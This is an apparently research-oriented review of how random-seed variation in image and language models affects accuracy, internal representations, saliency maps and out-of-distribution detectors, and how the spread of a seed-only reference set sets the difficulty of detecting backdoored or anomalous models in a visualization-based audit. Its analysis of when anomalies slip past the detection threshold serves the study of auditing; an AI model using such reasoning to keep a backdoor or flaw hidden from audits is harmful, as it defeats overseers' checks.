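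Jordan did not test pixelated images, but a short calculation rules out luck as the main cause of the 0.024 standard deviation. If models get 19.7% of 50,000 images right and make their mistakes independently, luck can produce a standard deviation of at most √(0.197 × 0.803 / 50,000), or about 0.0018. The measured figure is more than 13 times that, so some of the 50 ResNet-50s really are much better than others at recognising badly pixelated photographs.

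### Ten thousand seeds

Picard's *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) describes a larger search for unusually good and bad seeds and reaches a gloomier conclusion than Jordan's. Picard trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 seeds. Mean accuracy was 90.02%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, but individual seeds ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%. Computer vision researchers would usually treat a difference of 1.8 points as a real advance. Picard worried that many published improvements are partly luck, since people who keep adjusting a method until it works are also trying out new seeds.

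Each of these runs lasted only 30 seconds to save computing time, so Picard trained 500 more networks for twice as long. The spread stayed about the same after accuracy had stopped improving, and Picard concluded that some seeds are "intrinsically better than others". Jordan's experiment with the two halves of the test set suggests another explanation. More training does not remove luck on a fixed set of test pictures, so we would expect the spread to persist even if all the seeds were equally good. Testing the best networks on new pictures would show how much of their advantage was real.

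On ImageNet, Picard could afford only 50 seeds for each of three networks, and every network started from weights that had already been trained. The seed affected only the new final layer and the order of the training images. The results were still close to those from complete training runs:

| Network | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, pretrained with labels | 75.48% | 0.10 points | 75.25% to 75.69% |
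| ResNet-50, pretrained without labels | 75.15% | 0.08 points | 74.98% to 75.35% |
| Vision transformer, pretrained without labels | 76.83% | 0.11 points | 76.63% to 77.09% |

Picard thought these figures probably understated the effect of the seed, because the models shared starting weights. But D'Amour and colleagues trained their ResNet-50s from scratch, and their standard deviation was almost the same. That makes sense if most of the spread is luck on the validation set, since luck on 50,000 photographs would produce about the same spread with or without shared starting weights.

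Picard's three networks also allow a milder comparison than ResNet-50 and BiT. Two are ResNet-50s that were pretrained differently, and their mean accuracies differ by a third of a point, or three to four seed standard deviations. The third, a vision transformer, has a mean accuracy 1.35 points above the better ResNet-50, or more than 12 seed standard deviations. Even fairly ordinary choices by a developer can therefore matter several times as much as the seed, as Denain and Steinhardt assumed.

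More recently, *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026) reports results for three versions of a recognition system on ImageNet-R, with three training seeds each. The standard deviations across seeds were 0.12, 0.37 and 0.38 points, around the 0.18 that Jordan estimated for the same kind of images. A standard deviation from only three runs is very uncertain. Under the usual assumption of a normal distribution, the true value could be anywhere from about half to six times the measured one.

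### When seeds matter more

The ImageNet figures come from well-tested training procedures that run until the network has nearly stopped improving. With other procedures, models that differ only by seed can be much less alike.

How much accuracy varies between seeds depends partly on the length of training. When Jordan trained the CIFAR-10 models for only 4 passes through the training images, instead of 64, the standard deviation of test accuracy was 0.56 points. After removing the variation due to luck, the estimate was still 0.52 points, compared with 0.033 for the full 64 passes. Reference models trained for less time to save money would therefore vary more, even though they still differed only by seed.

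Training settings also affect how much accuracy varies between runs. Doubling the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights, from its best value raised the standard deviation only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but Jordan estimates that the variance due to real differences rose fivefold. Leaving out the random changes to the training images also made the runs less consistent. This lowered average accuracy to 87.5%, as did removing 80% of the training images, but the runs without random changes had 3.5 times as much variance.

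Large language models can be far less stable. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The smaller model's test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, or 0.21 after removing luck. For BERT-large, the standard deviation was 2.24 points, or 2.08 after removing luck, and accuracy could differ by more than 15 points between seeds. Jordan calls this pathological instability, and other researchers have suggested remedies such as a lower learning rate and longer training. Fine-tuning like this could produce a reference set with both good and nearly useless models, so an anomalous model would stand out less.

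The seed can also change what a language model relies on. D'Amour and colleagues measured how strongly models based on BERT associated occupations with gender, and found correlations from 0.3 to 0.7 depending on the seed. Someone who trained only one model and found a correlation of 0.3 might think the bias was fairly mild, even though the same program with another seed could have produced a much more biased model.

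D'Amour, Heller and their colleagues studied a system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They trained it with different seeds on pictures from several types of camera, then tested it on a type that was not in the training data. They report that the results varied more across seeds than ordinary validation would suggest. They found a similar pattern in a system for recognising skin conditions, where accuracy for particular skin types varied across seeds even though overall accuracy was stable.

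*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) covers how seed variation affects comparisons between two medical imaging methods. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra collected seed standard deviations from earlier studies and found values from 0.002 to 0.024 on the usual scales of 0 to 1. They then added a typical value of 0.01 to the uncertainty of each method's score. Testing on more patients reduces sampling error but not this added uncertainty. In their simulations, a one-point advantage was very likely to be a false alarm however large the test set was, and a convincing advantage had to be more than three points.

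This calculation may be too pessimistic. The seed figures came from test sets of 16 to 188 cases, and Jordan's results suggest that luck has a large effect on accuracy in sets that small. Sampling error already accounts for some of that luck, so the calculation may count it twice. Sanchez and colleagues themselves expect the variation between seeds to be smaller on larger test sets, although they think it may remain substantial for particular groups of patients.

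In the most extreme recent example, *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained 10 small networks to read handwritten digits, changing only the seed. For each network and each of 100 digits, they used a program to try to prove that no change to the image below a certain size could alter the network's answer. The networks' accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points, but the share of digits with a proof averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points.

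Part of that contrast comes from the study's design. Le and Cao stopped training each network as soon as it reached 99.4% accuracy on the test set, which kept the accuracies close together. The 28.9 is also the highest figure they report for any size of change. It occurs at a size where the program could find proofs for about half of the digits, which leaves the most room for networks to differ. The program was also limited to five minutes per proof, so a missing proof does not always mean the network was fragile.

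Luck in the choice of test digits explains very little of the difference between networks. Le and Cao repeated Jordan's experiment of splitting the test set in two, and for handwritten digits the networks with more proofs on one half also had more on the other, with a correlation of at least 0.966. When they did the same with networks that detect frost in pictures of Mars, the correlation was as low as 0.311, so a network's results on one half were a much less reliable guide to its results on the other.

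## How differently models behave at the same accuracy

Two ResNet-50s that differ only by seed have almost the same accuracy, but they give different answers to about one ImageNet photograph in six. Models that differ only by seed still give more similar answers than models with different architectures or training data. The detection test, however, compares pictures of networks' internals, and some kinds of saliency map change so much from one seed to the next that the differences outweigh what the maps have in common.

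### Two ways to score 76 out of 100

Suppose two models classify the same 100 photographs. Model A gets photographs 1 to 24 wrong and model B gets 5 to 28 wrong, so each scores 76%. They share 20 mistakes, but only B is right about photographs 1 to 4 and only A is right about 25 to 28. Error inconsistency is the share of inputs on which exactly one of two models is right, and here it is 8%.

The models can also give different wrong answers to the same photograph. If photograph 10 shows a wolf, A might answer "husky" and B "coyote". Suppose this happens on 8 of the 20 shared mistakes. The disagreement rate, the share of inputs on which two models give different answers, is then 16%. One model is right in half of these disagreements, and both are wrong in the other half.

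Equal accuracy only loosely limits error inconsistency. If two models both have accuracy p ≥ 0.5, their error inconsistency can be anything from 0 to 2(1 − p). If their mistakes were independent, it would be 2p(1 − p). For p = 0.76, the maximum is 48% and the value for independent mistakes is about 36%. The error inconsistency of real pairs is usually well below 36%, because some photographs are hard for nearly every model.

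### Eight thousand different answers

D'Amour and colleagues measured the average disagreement rate between pairs of their ResNet-50s, and did the same for BiT, the larger network they fine-tuned with 30 seeds.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 16.0% | 6.4% |
| ImageNet validation, only categories also in ObjectNet | 24.5% | 9.4% |
| ObjectNet | 50.9% | 25.3% |

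Two ResNet-50s typically give different answers on 8,000 of the 50,000 validation photographs but differ in accuracy by only about 0.12 percentage points, or 60 photographs.

ObjectNet shares only some of ImageNet's categories, so the middle row is a fairer baseline for it. The models disagree more often about those shared categories even on ordinary ImageNet photographs. ObjectNet's unusual settings then roughly double the ResNet-50s' disagreement rate, from 24.5% to 50.9%, and multiply BiT's by 2.7.

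BiT models disagree less than ResNet-50 models partly because they make fewer mistakes, which leaves them less room to differ. But their disagreement rate is also lower relative to their error rate. On ImageNet validation images, it is less than half the error rate for BiT, compared with about two thirds for ResNet-50. The BiT models also shared most of their training. How similar models are when they differ only by seed can therefore vary considerably, depending on how much of the training the seed controls.

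### Why the accuracies still match

Models can disagree often and still have nearly equal accuracy because their differences mostly cancel out.

Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, compared two ResNet-50s that differed only in their random initialization. Exactly one model was right on 8.5% of ImageNet validation photographs, or about 4,250. The gap between their scores depends only on how those photographs divide between the two models. If a fair coin decided which model was right on each one, the gap would have a standard deviation of √4,250, or about 65 photographs, which is 0.13 percentage points.

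D'Amour and colleagues found that a single model's accuracy varies across seeds with a standard deviation of 0.11 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.16 points for the gap between two models. The numbers are close, even though the networks came from different training recipes. Thousands of differences that favour neither model should produce about this small a spread in accuracy.

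The spread in accuracy is a poor measure of how similarly models behave. If two models' mistakes were independent, exactly one would be right on about 36% of the photographs, and the coin-toss calculation would still give a standard deviation of only 0.27 points. Error inconsistency would be four times as high, but the spread in accuracy would only double. The 0.001 figure that Denain and Steinhardt cited is therefore poor evidence that the classifiers behave alike, although it is good evidence that no seed produces a much better classifier.

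### Seeds compared with larger changes

Their argument could still hold despite this objection, because the reference models don't have to be identical, only more alike than realistic models are. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues made a direct comparison by measuring the error inconsistency between one base ResNet-50 and 50 other models. All the models had accuracies between 74% and 78%, so large differences in accuracy could not explain the results.

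| What differs from the base ResNet-50 | Number of models | Error inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| Seed only | 1 | 8.5% |
| Training settings | 26 | 8.5% to 11.3% |
| Architecture | 17 | 10.3% to 14.7% |
| Training method, with the same data | 2 | 12.5% to 12.8% |
| Training data, often with a new method too | 4 | 12.5% to 23.0% |

The training settings include the learning rate and dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. The architectures range from MobileNet-V2, a network designed to run on phones, to a vision transformer. SimCLR, one of the models with a different training method, first learns to recognise two altered versions of the same image as a pair, then learns the labels. The highest figure is for ALIGN, which learned from images and accompanying text and classified ImageNet photographs without training on ImageNet's labels.

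The pair that differs only by seed is the most alike, so a seed-only reference set is the least varied by this measure, which supports Denain and Steinhardt. But changing the seed alone still produces 58% as much error inconsistency as the most different architecture in the table, and 82% as much as the least different one. The average over the 17 architectures is 11.7%, and the seed alone produces nearly three quarters of that. Two ResNet-50s trained with the same recipe differ in their mistakes almost as much as a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121, whose error inconsistency is 10.8%.

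Each larger change in the table also includes the smaller ones. A model with a new architecture also has new starting weights, and often new training settings to suit it. So the 10.8% for DenseNet-121 includes the effect of the seed as well as that of the architecture. Much of it is probably variation that would also have appeared between two ResNet-50s with different seeds.

The top row is less certain than the others because it comes from one pair of models. With 50,000 photographs, sampling error is only about 0.1 percentage points, but another pair of seeds could give a somewhat different result. Small differences in accuracy also inflate some of the figures, since a model that is two points worse than the base must have an error inconsistency of at least 2%. For example, the ResNet-50 with the heaviest dropout in the table has an accuracy of 74.5% and an error inconsistency of 10.6%,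 part of which comes from its lower accuracy. Label smoothing, which trains a network to be less certain of its answers, gives a cleaner comparison. At a moderate strength, it gave an accuracy of 76.24%, against 76.20% for the model with only a new seed, and an error inconsistency of 9.1%, against 8.5%, so this change of recipe had a real but small effect.

The differences between seeds also seem to have less of a pattern. A new seed mostly changes which photographs a model gets wrong. When Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues looked at photographs that only one of two models got right, models from different seeds were about equally confident. Models with different architectures tended to be more confident on the photographs that they alone got right, though not on any particular group of categories. CLIP, another model trained on images and text, was better than the ResNet-50 on man-made objects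 and worse on nature.

Combining two models also improves accuracy more when they differ by more than random seed. Averaging the outputs of the base model and its reseeded copy gave an accuracy of 77.3%, about a point better than either alone. Combining the base model with ALIGN, which is slightly less accurate, gave 83.4%.

### Whether the insides match

Two networks could give the same answers but reach them differently, or give different answers after very similar processing. To measure how similar the processing is, researchers compare the two networks' activations on the same images. They can't simply match the first neuron in one with the first neuron in the other, because a network works just as well with its neurons in a different order. Similarity measures vary in which differences of this kind they ignore, and they give conflicting results on how similar networks trained from different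 seeds are.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, note that earlier studies had found little similarity between the middle layers of networks with different starting weights. They proposed CKA, which compares networks without matching their neurons. For each network, it tabulates how similar the activations are for every pair of images, then measures how well the two tables agree. By this measure, a layer in one network corresponds to the same layer in a network trained from another seed. CKA can also find corresponding layers across different architectures.

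They found that two such networks mainly shared the strongest directions in their activations, the ones along which the images vary most. The weaker directions had less in common, so whether two seeds look alike depends on how much weight a measure gives to those directions.

A small example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a network's activations vary in just two directions, with strengths of 10 and 1, and a second network has the same directions with strengths of 10 and 3. Ding and colleagues worked out what three kinds of measure do in cases like this:

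- Measures based on canonical correlation analysis, such as PWCCA, give a distance of exactly 0. They ignore the strength of a direction and only check whether both networks have it.
- CKA gives 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. It depends on squared strengths, so the strong direction swamps the weak one.
- Orthogonal Procrustes, which rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible and then measures what is left, gives 0.037 on a scale from 0 to 2.

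Real networks from different seeds don't share exactly the same directions, so the problem reverses. Because PWCCA gives weak directions too much weight, random differences in them can make two networks look very different. That may be why it rated the seventh layers of two BERT models from different seeds as so far apart. CKA could distinguish the other model's seventh layer from the fourth and tenth layers of the same model. Procrustes fell between the two and could distinguish layers only when they were four or five apart.

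Procrustes also fell between the other two methods in sensitivity when Ding and colleagues deleted directions from BERT's last layer, detecting the damage after about 85% of the directions were gone. So whether seed-only models look alike inside depends on the method used to compare them, even for the same pair of networks. They will look similar under a method that depends on the strongest directions, but may not under one that picks up fine detail.

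In a more practical test, Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues pooled the last-layer features of the base ResNet-50 with those of another model, ranked them by diversity, and trained a simple classifier on the top ones. To reach 76% accuracy, the classifier needed 2,304 features when the two models differed only by seed, 2,057 when they differed in training settings, 1,392 when they differed in architecture, and 512 when they differed in training data. When two models' features overlap more, one model adds less to the other and the classifier needs more features, so the seed-only pair was the most alike by this test too. The figure of 512, which comes from pairing the ResNet with CLIP, may partly reflect the quality of CLIP's features rather than how different they are.

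They also compared CKA with error consistency across six networks, including the ResNet, CLIP and SimCLR, and found that the two were not well correlated. The similarity of two networks' answers is therefore not a reliable guide to the similarity of their internals. This is a problem for any argument that infers similar internals from similar accuracy, because it must first infer similar answers from accuracy and then similar internals from those answers.

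### Saliency maps from thirty seeds

The most relevant evidence comes from comparing saliency maps directly. In *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023) trained 30 copies of each of several image classifiers, changing only the random elements of training, and made saliency maps of the same photographs with every copy. Their main dataset was Imagenette, a part of ImageNet with ten easily distinguished categories, at a resolution of 128 by 128 pixels.

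For each photograph, they calculated the average map μ over the 30 copies, and the standard deviation σ of each pixel across copies. They then divided the overall size of the first by the overall size of the second:

signal-to-noise ratio = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

The double bars mean that each pixel's value is squared, the squares are added up, and the square root is taken. If every seed gave the same map, σ would be 0 and the ratio would be infinite. If the ratio is below 1, the part of the map that depends on the seed is larger than the part that the copies share. Here are the averages for some of their methods on Imagenette:

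| Method | ResNet-18 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| SHAP | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Grad-CAM, a middle layer | 1.17 | 1.25 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 2.36 | 3.17 |

Integrated Gradients and last-layer Grad-CAM, both used in the detection test, differ greatly in how much of their maps is common to all seeds. A ratio of s means that roughly s²/(1 + s²) of a single map's squared strength is common to all seeds. For Integrated Gradients, this share is about a third with ResNet-18 and a quarter with ResNet-101, compared with 85% and 91% for Grad-CAM.

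The maps can disagree about whole areas of an image, not just in fine speckle. In one photograph of a golf ball, the area highlighted by a single network's gradient map barely overlapped with the area highlighted by the average map. Woerl and colleagues chose this example because it was striking, so it doesn't show what usually happens. As a check, they also compared the maps of four photographs using structural similarity instead of pixel differences. The methods ranked in a similar order, although LIME, another explanation method, did worse.

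Similar accuracy therefore does not seem to imply similar Integrated Gradients maps. The 30 ResNet-18s all had accuracies between 87.4% and 89.1%, yet most of the content of their maps came from the seed. If the same is true of the 12 reference models in *Auditing Visualizations*, their Integrated Gradients maps were not very similar either, and an anomaly had to change the maps a lot to stand out.

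The numbers may not carry over, because the reference models were ResNet-50s that learned all 1,000 ImageNet categories from larger images, and the detection test also used LPIPS, which is more sensitive to changes in some pixels than in others. But the noise remained when Woerl and colleagues tested the obvious technical explanations for it. Slower, more conventional training gave a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.79 for plain gradients. In a separate experiment, they gave every copy the same starting weights, so that only the other random choices in training differed. The ratio rose only from 0.69 to 0.83, so the starting weights are not the only source of the differences.

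In experiments with small networks on pictures of clothing, wider networks had steadier maps, deeper ones had noisier maps, and purely linear ones had by far the steadiest. Averaging the maps of many copies cancels out the random parts, and with 30 copies the ratio rises about 5.5-fold. Someone checking a single suspect model can't do this because there is only one copy.

Steady maps do not guarantee detection, though. Grad-CAM was the steadiest method in Woerl and colleagues' experiments, but Denain and Steinhardt found that it detected only one of the four models with spurious cues, while Integrated Gradients, though noisy, detected all four. An anomaly stands out when it changes the maps more than a change of seed does, so a method whose maps barely respond to either is no more useful than one whose maps respond strongly to both.

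Woerl and colleagues did not measure Guided Backpropagation or caricatures, but they did try a related method, in which an optimisation program draws an image that strongly activates a network's output for one category. Images drawn using 20 networks at once were cleaner and seemed to show more complete features than images drawn using one. Single networks appear to capture a category less fully, and different seeds may miss different parts of it, though this is based on looking at the images rather than on measurement.

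Much of the variation also disappears when a method summarises the maps. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) describes a method that divides images into regions, scores each region's contribution, and compares models by the correlations between their scores. Across training runs with different seeds, two of its three kinds of correlation remained highly stable for both ResNet-50 and Inception-V3, and the third was slightly less stable. The paper starts from the same premise as Woerl and colleagues, that the maps vary between seeds, so the stability must come at least partly from how the method summarises them. The spread of a seed-only reference set therefore depends on the final number that a test compares as well as the kind of map used to compute it.

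### Ten seeds, seven detectors

Research on out-of-distribution detection also shows how much the seed can affect a tool that relies on a network's internals. An out-of-distribution detector uses a trained classifier to flag images unlike those the classifier was trained on. These detectors look for abnormal inputs, not abnormal models, but many use the classifier's last-layer features, so they are sensitive to changes in those features.

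Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023), in *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, trained ten copies of a ResNet on CIFAR-10, each with a different seed. Their accuracy was about 93%, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 points. They used seven detectors with each copy to tell CIFAR-10 pictures from photographs of house numbers. The table gives AUROC as a percentage for four of the detectors.

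| Detector | What it reads | Mean | Standard deviation | Best seed minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | Features | 76.8 | 14.9 | 50.0 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Features | 78.3 | 6.3 | 23.0 |
| Largest output | Outputs | 84.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Highest confidence | Outputs | 85.8 | 1.1 | 3.3 |

The nearest-neighbour detector measures how far a picture's features are from those of the closest training pictures. Its rank among the seven detectors ranged from best to worst depending on the seed. A researcher who tried all seven on a single trained network could have reached almost any conclusion about the nearest-neighbour detector.

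The choice of test pictures can't explain this, because the AUROC varied by only about one point when Szyc and colleagues kept the network the same and drew 100 different random samples of unfamiliar pictures. Their explanation for the differences between seeds is that a classifier only has to keep the categories apart, which many arrangements of the features do equally well. The distance-based detectors also have to model where each category's features lie, from 5,000 training pictures per category in a space of about 2,000 dimensions, so their results are very sensitive to the arrangement that a particular seed produces.

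The methods that read only the outputs were steadier on images, but not always on other data. With BERT and news articles, accuracy across eight seeds had a standard deviation of 0.11 points, but the AUROC of the highest-confidence detector varied by 35.7 points and that of the nearest-neighbour detector by 14.8. So models that differ only by seed can vary in their outputs as well as their internals.

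Szyc and colleagues also compared three publicly available versions of ResNet for CIFAR-10, which differ in details of the architecture. The largest-output detector scored between 70.1 and 89.0 on the house-number task, a much wider range than across the ten seeds. The nearest-neighbour detector scored between 88.9 and 93.6, a much narrower range than across the seeds. The comparison is rough because three networks will usually vary less than ten, and the two experiments used different networks. Still, it suggests that the order in Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues' table may not hold in general. A new seed may change a network's mistakes less than a new architecture does, but change some measurement of its features more.

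These experiments used networks trained from scratch on small images, and the instability may be less severe on ImageNet. They still show that a tool can find very different things inside networks whose accuracies have a standard deviation of a third of a percentage point.

### A small slice of the possible models

A similar problem arises when researchers compare two architectures. They often train each with several seeds and compare the two groups of scores. *We need to talk about random seeds* (Bethard, 2022) argues that this is risky because an architecture can produce a family of models with different learning rates, batch sizes and other settings, and varying only the seed gives "a small biased slice of the family".

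Models that differ only by random seed are a small, biased slice of their family. The slice is small because most of what could vary has stayed the same. It is biased because all its members share one set of choices, so even their average may be far from the average of the family. Adding more seeds makes the estimate of that slice more precise but doesn't bring it any closer to the rest of the family. Bethard recommends varying all the settings when comparing families.

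Bethard accepts some experiments that vary only the seed. This is the right way to measure how sensitive a model is to the seed, as D'Amour and colleagues did with their 50 ResNet-50s. It becomes a problem when the models have to represent a wider group. The reference set in *Auditing Visualizations* has to represent normal models, so it has the same weakness as the comparisons Bethard criticises.

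Researchers often compare models that differ only by random seed. Bethard read 85 papers on language processing that mentioned both neural networks and random seeds, and judged that 48 used seeds in a risky way. In 24 of those, the researchers compared groups of models that differed only by seed, and in the other 24 they used a single fixed seed, which can't show how much the results depend on the seed. Bethard sorted the papers alone and counted only one main use for each, so these are rough figures for one field up to 2021.

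Bouthillier and colleagues gave similar advice in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021). They found that data sampling, starting weights and the choice of training settings all markedly affect benchmark results, and recommended randomising as many of these as possible.

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compares models that share an architecture and training data but differ by more than random seed. It uses 56 ResNet-50s, all trained on ImageNet but with different recipes. The recipes included many ways of altering the training images, longer and more elaborate training schedules, contrastive methods like SimCLR, and adversarial training. The paper tests each model with 21 out-of-distribution detectors on eight sets of unfamiliar images.

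Across all 56 models, a classifier's accuracy was almost no guide to how well the detectors recognized unfamiliar images, with a rank correlation of 0.04. Many researchers had assumed that more accurate classifiers would make detection better. This was true on average among models with accuracies up to 76.19%, that of the original ResNet-50 recipe, for which the correlation was 0.38. Above that level, the benefit had clearly stopped, though the correlation of −0.08 was too weak to say that more accuracy does much harm on average.

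Detectors varied widely around the average. On the most accurate models, some lost a good deal of performance and others lost almost none. Krumpl and colleagues trace this partly to modern training recipes such as MixUp, which trains a network on blends of two images. These recipes compress the network's features and bring its largest outputs closer together, so detectors that depend on the usual pattern of outputs or activations do worse. Detectors based on the geometry of the features were comparatively stable, but no detector was best for every recipe.

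Some of the variation among the 56 models may come from the seed, since each model used a different recipe and changing the recipe also changes the random choices made in training. Szyc and colleagues' results suggest that the seed's contribution could be large for some detectors. But the seed is unlikely to explain an effect that depends on the type of recipe, such as the compressed features after MixUp.

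The collection also shows that researchers have to decide which models count as normal. Krumpl and colleagues included adversarially trained ResNet-50s as one of several families of ordinary ImageNet models, whereas Denain and Steinhardt included them among the anomalies their test was meant to catch.

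## How the spread of the reference set sets the difficulty

The more the normal models vary, the larger an anomaly usually has to be for a test to detect it. How much larger depends on what the test measures and how it uses distances to classify a model as normal or anomalous.

### From distances to a score

Suppose a method makes a picture z from the suspect model and one photograph, and pictures z₁ to z₁₂ from the 12 reference models and the same photograph. The anomaly score in *Auditing Visualizations* is then

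A = (average of d(z, zᵢ) over the 12 reference models) ÷ (average of d(zᵢ, zⱼ) over the 66 pairs of reference models)

where d is the LPIPS distance between two pictures. A score of 1 means that the suspect is as far from the normal models, on average, as they are from each other. For caricatures, Denain and Steinhardt averaged the scores over seven layers of the network as well as the 50 photographs. To count as detected, the suspect must have a higher average than every reference model.

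To see how the spread of the reference set affects the score, think of each picture as a point, with the normal pictures scattered at random around a common centre. Let σ² be their average squared distance from that centre. Two normal pictures deviate from the centre in unrelated directions, so the average squared distance between them is σ² + σ², or 2σ². An anomaly then shifts the suspect's picture by a distance δ, without changing the size of its random deviation. This adds δ² to its average squared distance from a normal picture, which becomes 2σ² + δ². The expected score is therefore about

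(2σ² + δ²) ÷ 2σ² = 1 + δ²/(2σ²)

Because σ is squared, doubling the scatter of the normal models cuts the score's excess over 1 to a quarter. In a made-up example, an anomaly that scores 1.20 against one reference set would score 1.05 against a set with twice the scatter. The shift would have to double to bring the score back to 1.20.

Squared distances suit this test because LPIPS, according to the formula in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, squares the differences between activations before adding them up. With ordinary distances, the same anomaly would score about 1.10 and then 1.02, so the excess would still shrink to roughly a quarter.

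LPIPS also scales the activations at each position to the same length before comparing them, which limits how far apart two pictures can be. If the normal pictures were half that maximum distance apart, no anomaly could score above 2.

In the simple model, noisy saliency maps also make anomalies harder to detect. Woerl and colleagues found a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.70 for Integrated Gradients on a ResNet-18. At that ratio, even an anomaly that erased everything the maps had in common would have a δ² of only 0.70² × σ², or 0.49σ², and a score of about 1.25. For last-layer Grad-CAM, with a ratio of 2.36, the score would be about 3.8. These scores are only a rough guide to the detection test, which uses LPIPS instead of comparing pixels.

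### What a wider reference set changes

A suspect's score matters only relative to the normal models' scores. If the normal models' scatter doubles evenly, their own scores stay the same, because the averages in the numerator and denominator both grow fourfold. Suppose the highest normal score stays at 1.10 while the suspect's score drops from 1.20 to 1.05. The method then no longer detects the anomaly.

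The drop can be even larger if the suspect varies less than the new reference models, because the figure of 1.05 applies when they vary equally. The suspect might be a ResNet-50 that differs from the centre only by its seed and its anomaly, while the reference models come from many architectures. Its score in the same example would then be about 0.68, and it would look more typical than most of the normal models.

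Reference sets rarely widen evenly, though, and a single unusual normal model can make detection harder by raising the threshold. Suppose the average squared distance between two normal pictures is 1, and the anomaly adds 0.2. If one of the 12 normal models is replaced with a harmless but odd one, whose distance from every other model is 0.6 larger than usual, the average over the 66 pairs rises to 1.1. The suspect's average distance rises from 1.2 to 1.25, so its score falls only from 1.20 to 1.14. But the odd model, compared with the other 11, scores 1.6 ÷ 1.1, or 1.45. The method misses the anomaly, almost entirely because the odd model's score raises the threshold.

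Statisticians have studied a similar problem in outlier detection generally. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) explains why outliers in the reference data make a standard ranking test conservative, meaning that its false alarm rate falls below the nominal rate. As a result, the test also misses more real outliers.

The divisor in the score does not affect the verdict on any single photograph, because it is the same for the suspect and the normal models. It matters only when Denain and Steinhardt average the scores over 50 photographs. The divisor is large for photographs on which the normal models' pictures differ widely, so a given difference in distance on those photographs counts for less in the average.

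### When a miss becomes a detection

A method that misses an anomaly among near-identical models will also miss it among more varied ones if the normal pictures all move away from their centre in proportion while the suspect stays where it is. The normal scores then don't change, and the suspect's score can only fall or stay the same.

A more spread-out reference set does not always make detection harder. Suppose a single number summarises each model's picture. Four reference models have the values 4, 10, 10 and 10, and the suspect has 12. The model at 4 is further from the others, on average, than the suspect is, so the method misses the suspect. Now add four more harmless models with the values 3, 4, 4 and 5. The reference set is more spread out, but values near 4 are now common, so the suspect is the furthest from the rest and the method detects it.

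In this example, the narrow set happened to contain an outlier, but its value was ordinary once the extra models were included. With only 12 reference models, one odd seed could have the same effect.

Reference models trained in more varied ways may vary less in the quantity that the test measures, as results for the nearest-neighbour detector in Szyc and colleagues' experiments suggest. In that case, replacing a seed-only reference set with a mixture of architectures could make an anomaly easier to find.

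A method that fails on a seed-only reference set will probably also fail on a realistic one, but the formula does not guarantee it. Failure is most likely when the models in the realistic set spread out in many directions around the seed-only models. It is least likely when the method originally missed the anomaly by a small margin or because of one unusual normal model.

### The same drop in accuracy against different sets

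In *Auditing Visualizations*, the backdoors lowered validation accuracy by at most 0.01, or one percentage point. The standard deviation across seeds is 0.001, so a full one-point drop is 10 standard deviations. If the test compared only accuracy, using squared distances, a model with that drop would score 1 + 10²/2, or 51, far too high for a model that differs only by seed.

A missing class is much harder to notice. It would reduce a typical ResNet-50's correct answers by about 38 out of 50,000, or 0.076 percentage points. That drop is about three quarters of a standard deviation and gives a score of about 1.29.

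This score is higher than the 1.20 in the earlier example, but it would rarely lead to a detection. Accuracy is a single number, so the scores of normal models vary a lot, and the most unusual of 12 normal models would typically score about 2. A picture has thousands of pixels and the test uses 50 photographs, so chance differences partly cancel out and the scores of normal models should be closer together. The same score can therefore be strong evidence of an anomaly for one measurement and no evidence for another.

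Now suppose the normal models' accuracies range from 74% to 78%, as they did for the varied models that Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues compared. If they are spread evenly over that range, their standard deviation is about 1.15 points. A backdoored model that has dropped from 76% to 75% is less than one standard deviation from the mean, so its accuracy gives no reason to suspect it, even though a drop of the same size was obvious in the previous example.

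The stark anomalies would still stand out in this wider set. The model that learned from stylized photographs had an accuracy of 60.2%, and the models trained with random noise reached 40% at most. But Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues deliberately restricted the range of accuracies. They left several models out of their main comparison, among them an EfficientNet with an accuracy of 80.89% and a model that scored 63.25% without training on ImageNet's labels. If both counted as normal, the stylized model would be only three points below the range.

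Accuracy on stress tests has the same problem even if the reference models differ only by seed. The table shows how unusual a two-point drop would be among the ResNet-50s that D'Amour and colleagues trained.

| Test images | Standard deviation across seeds, in points | Two-point drop, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 0.1 | 20 |
| ObjectNet | 0.2 | 10 |
| Altered brightness | 0.3 | 6.7 |
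| Motion blur | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| Altered contrast | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| Pixelated | 2.4 | 0.8 |

On pixelated images, a two-point drop in accuracy means losing about a tenth of the model's correct answers, yet it is within the normal variation between seeds. The same drop would be obvious on ObjectNet. Every row uses the same 50 reference networks, so whether a seed-only reference set is "narrow" depends on what the test measures.

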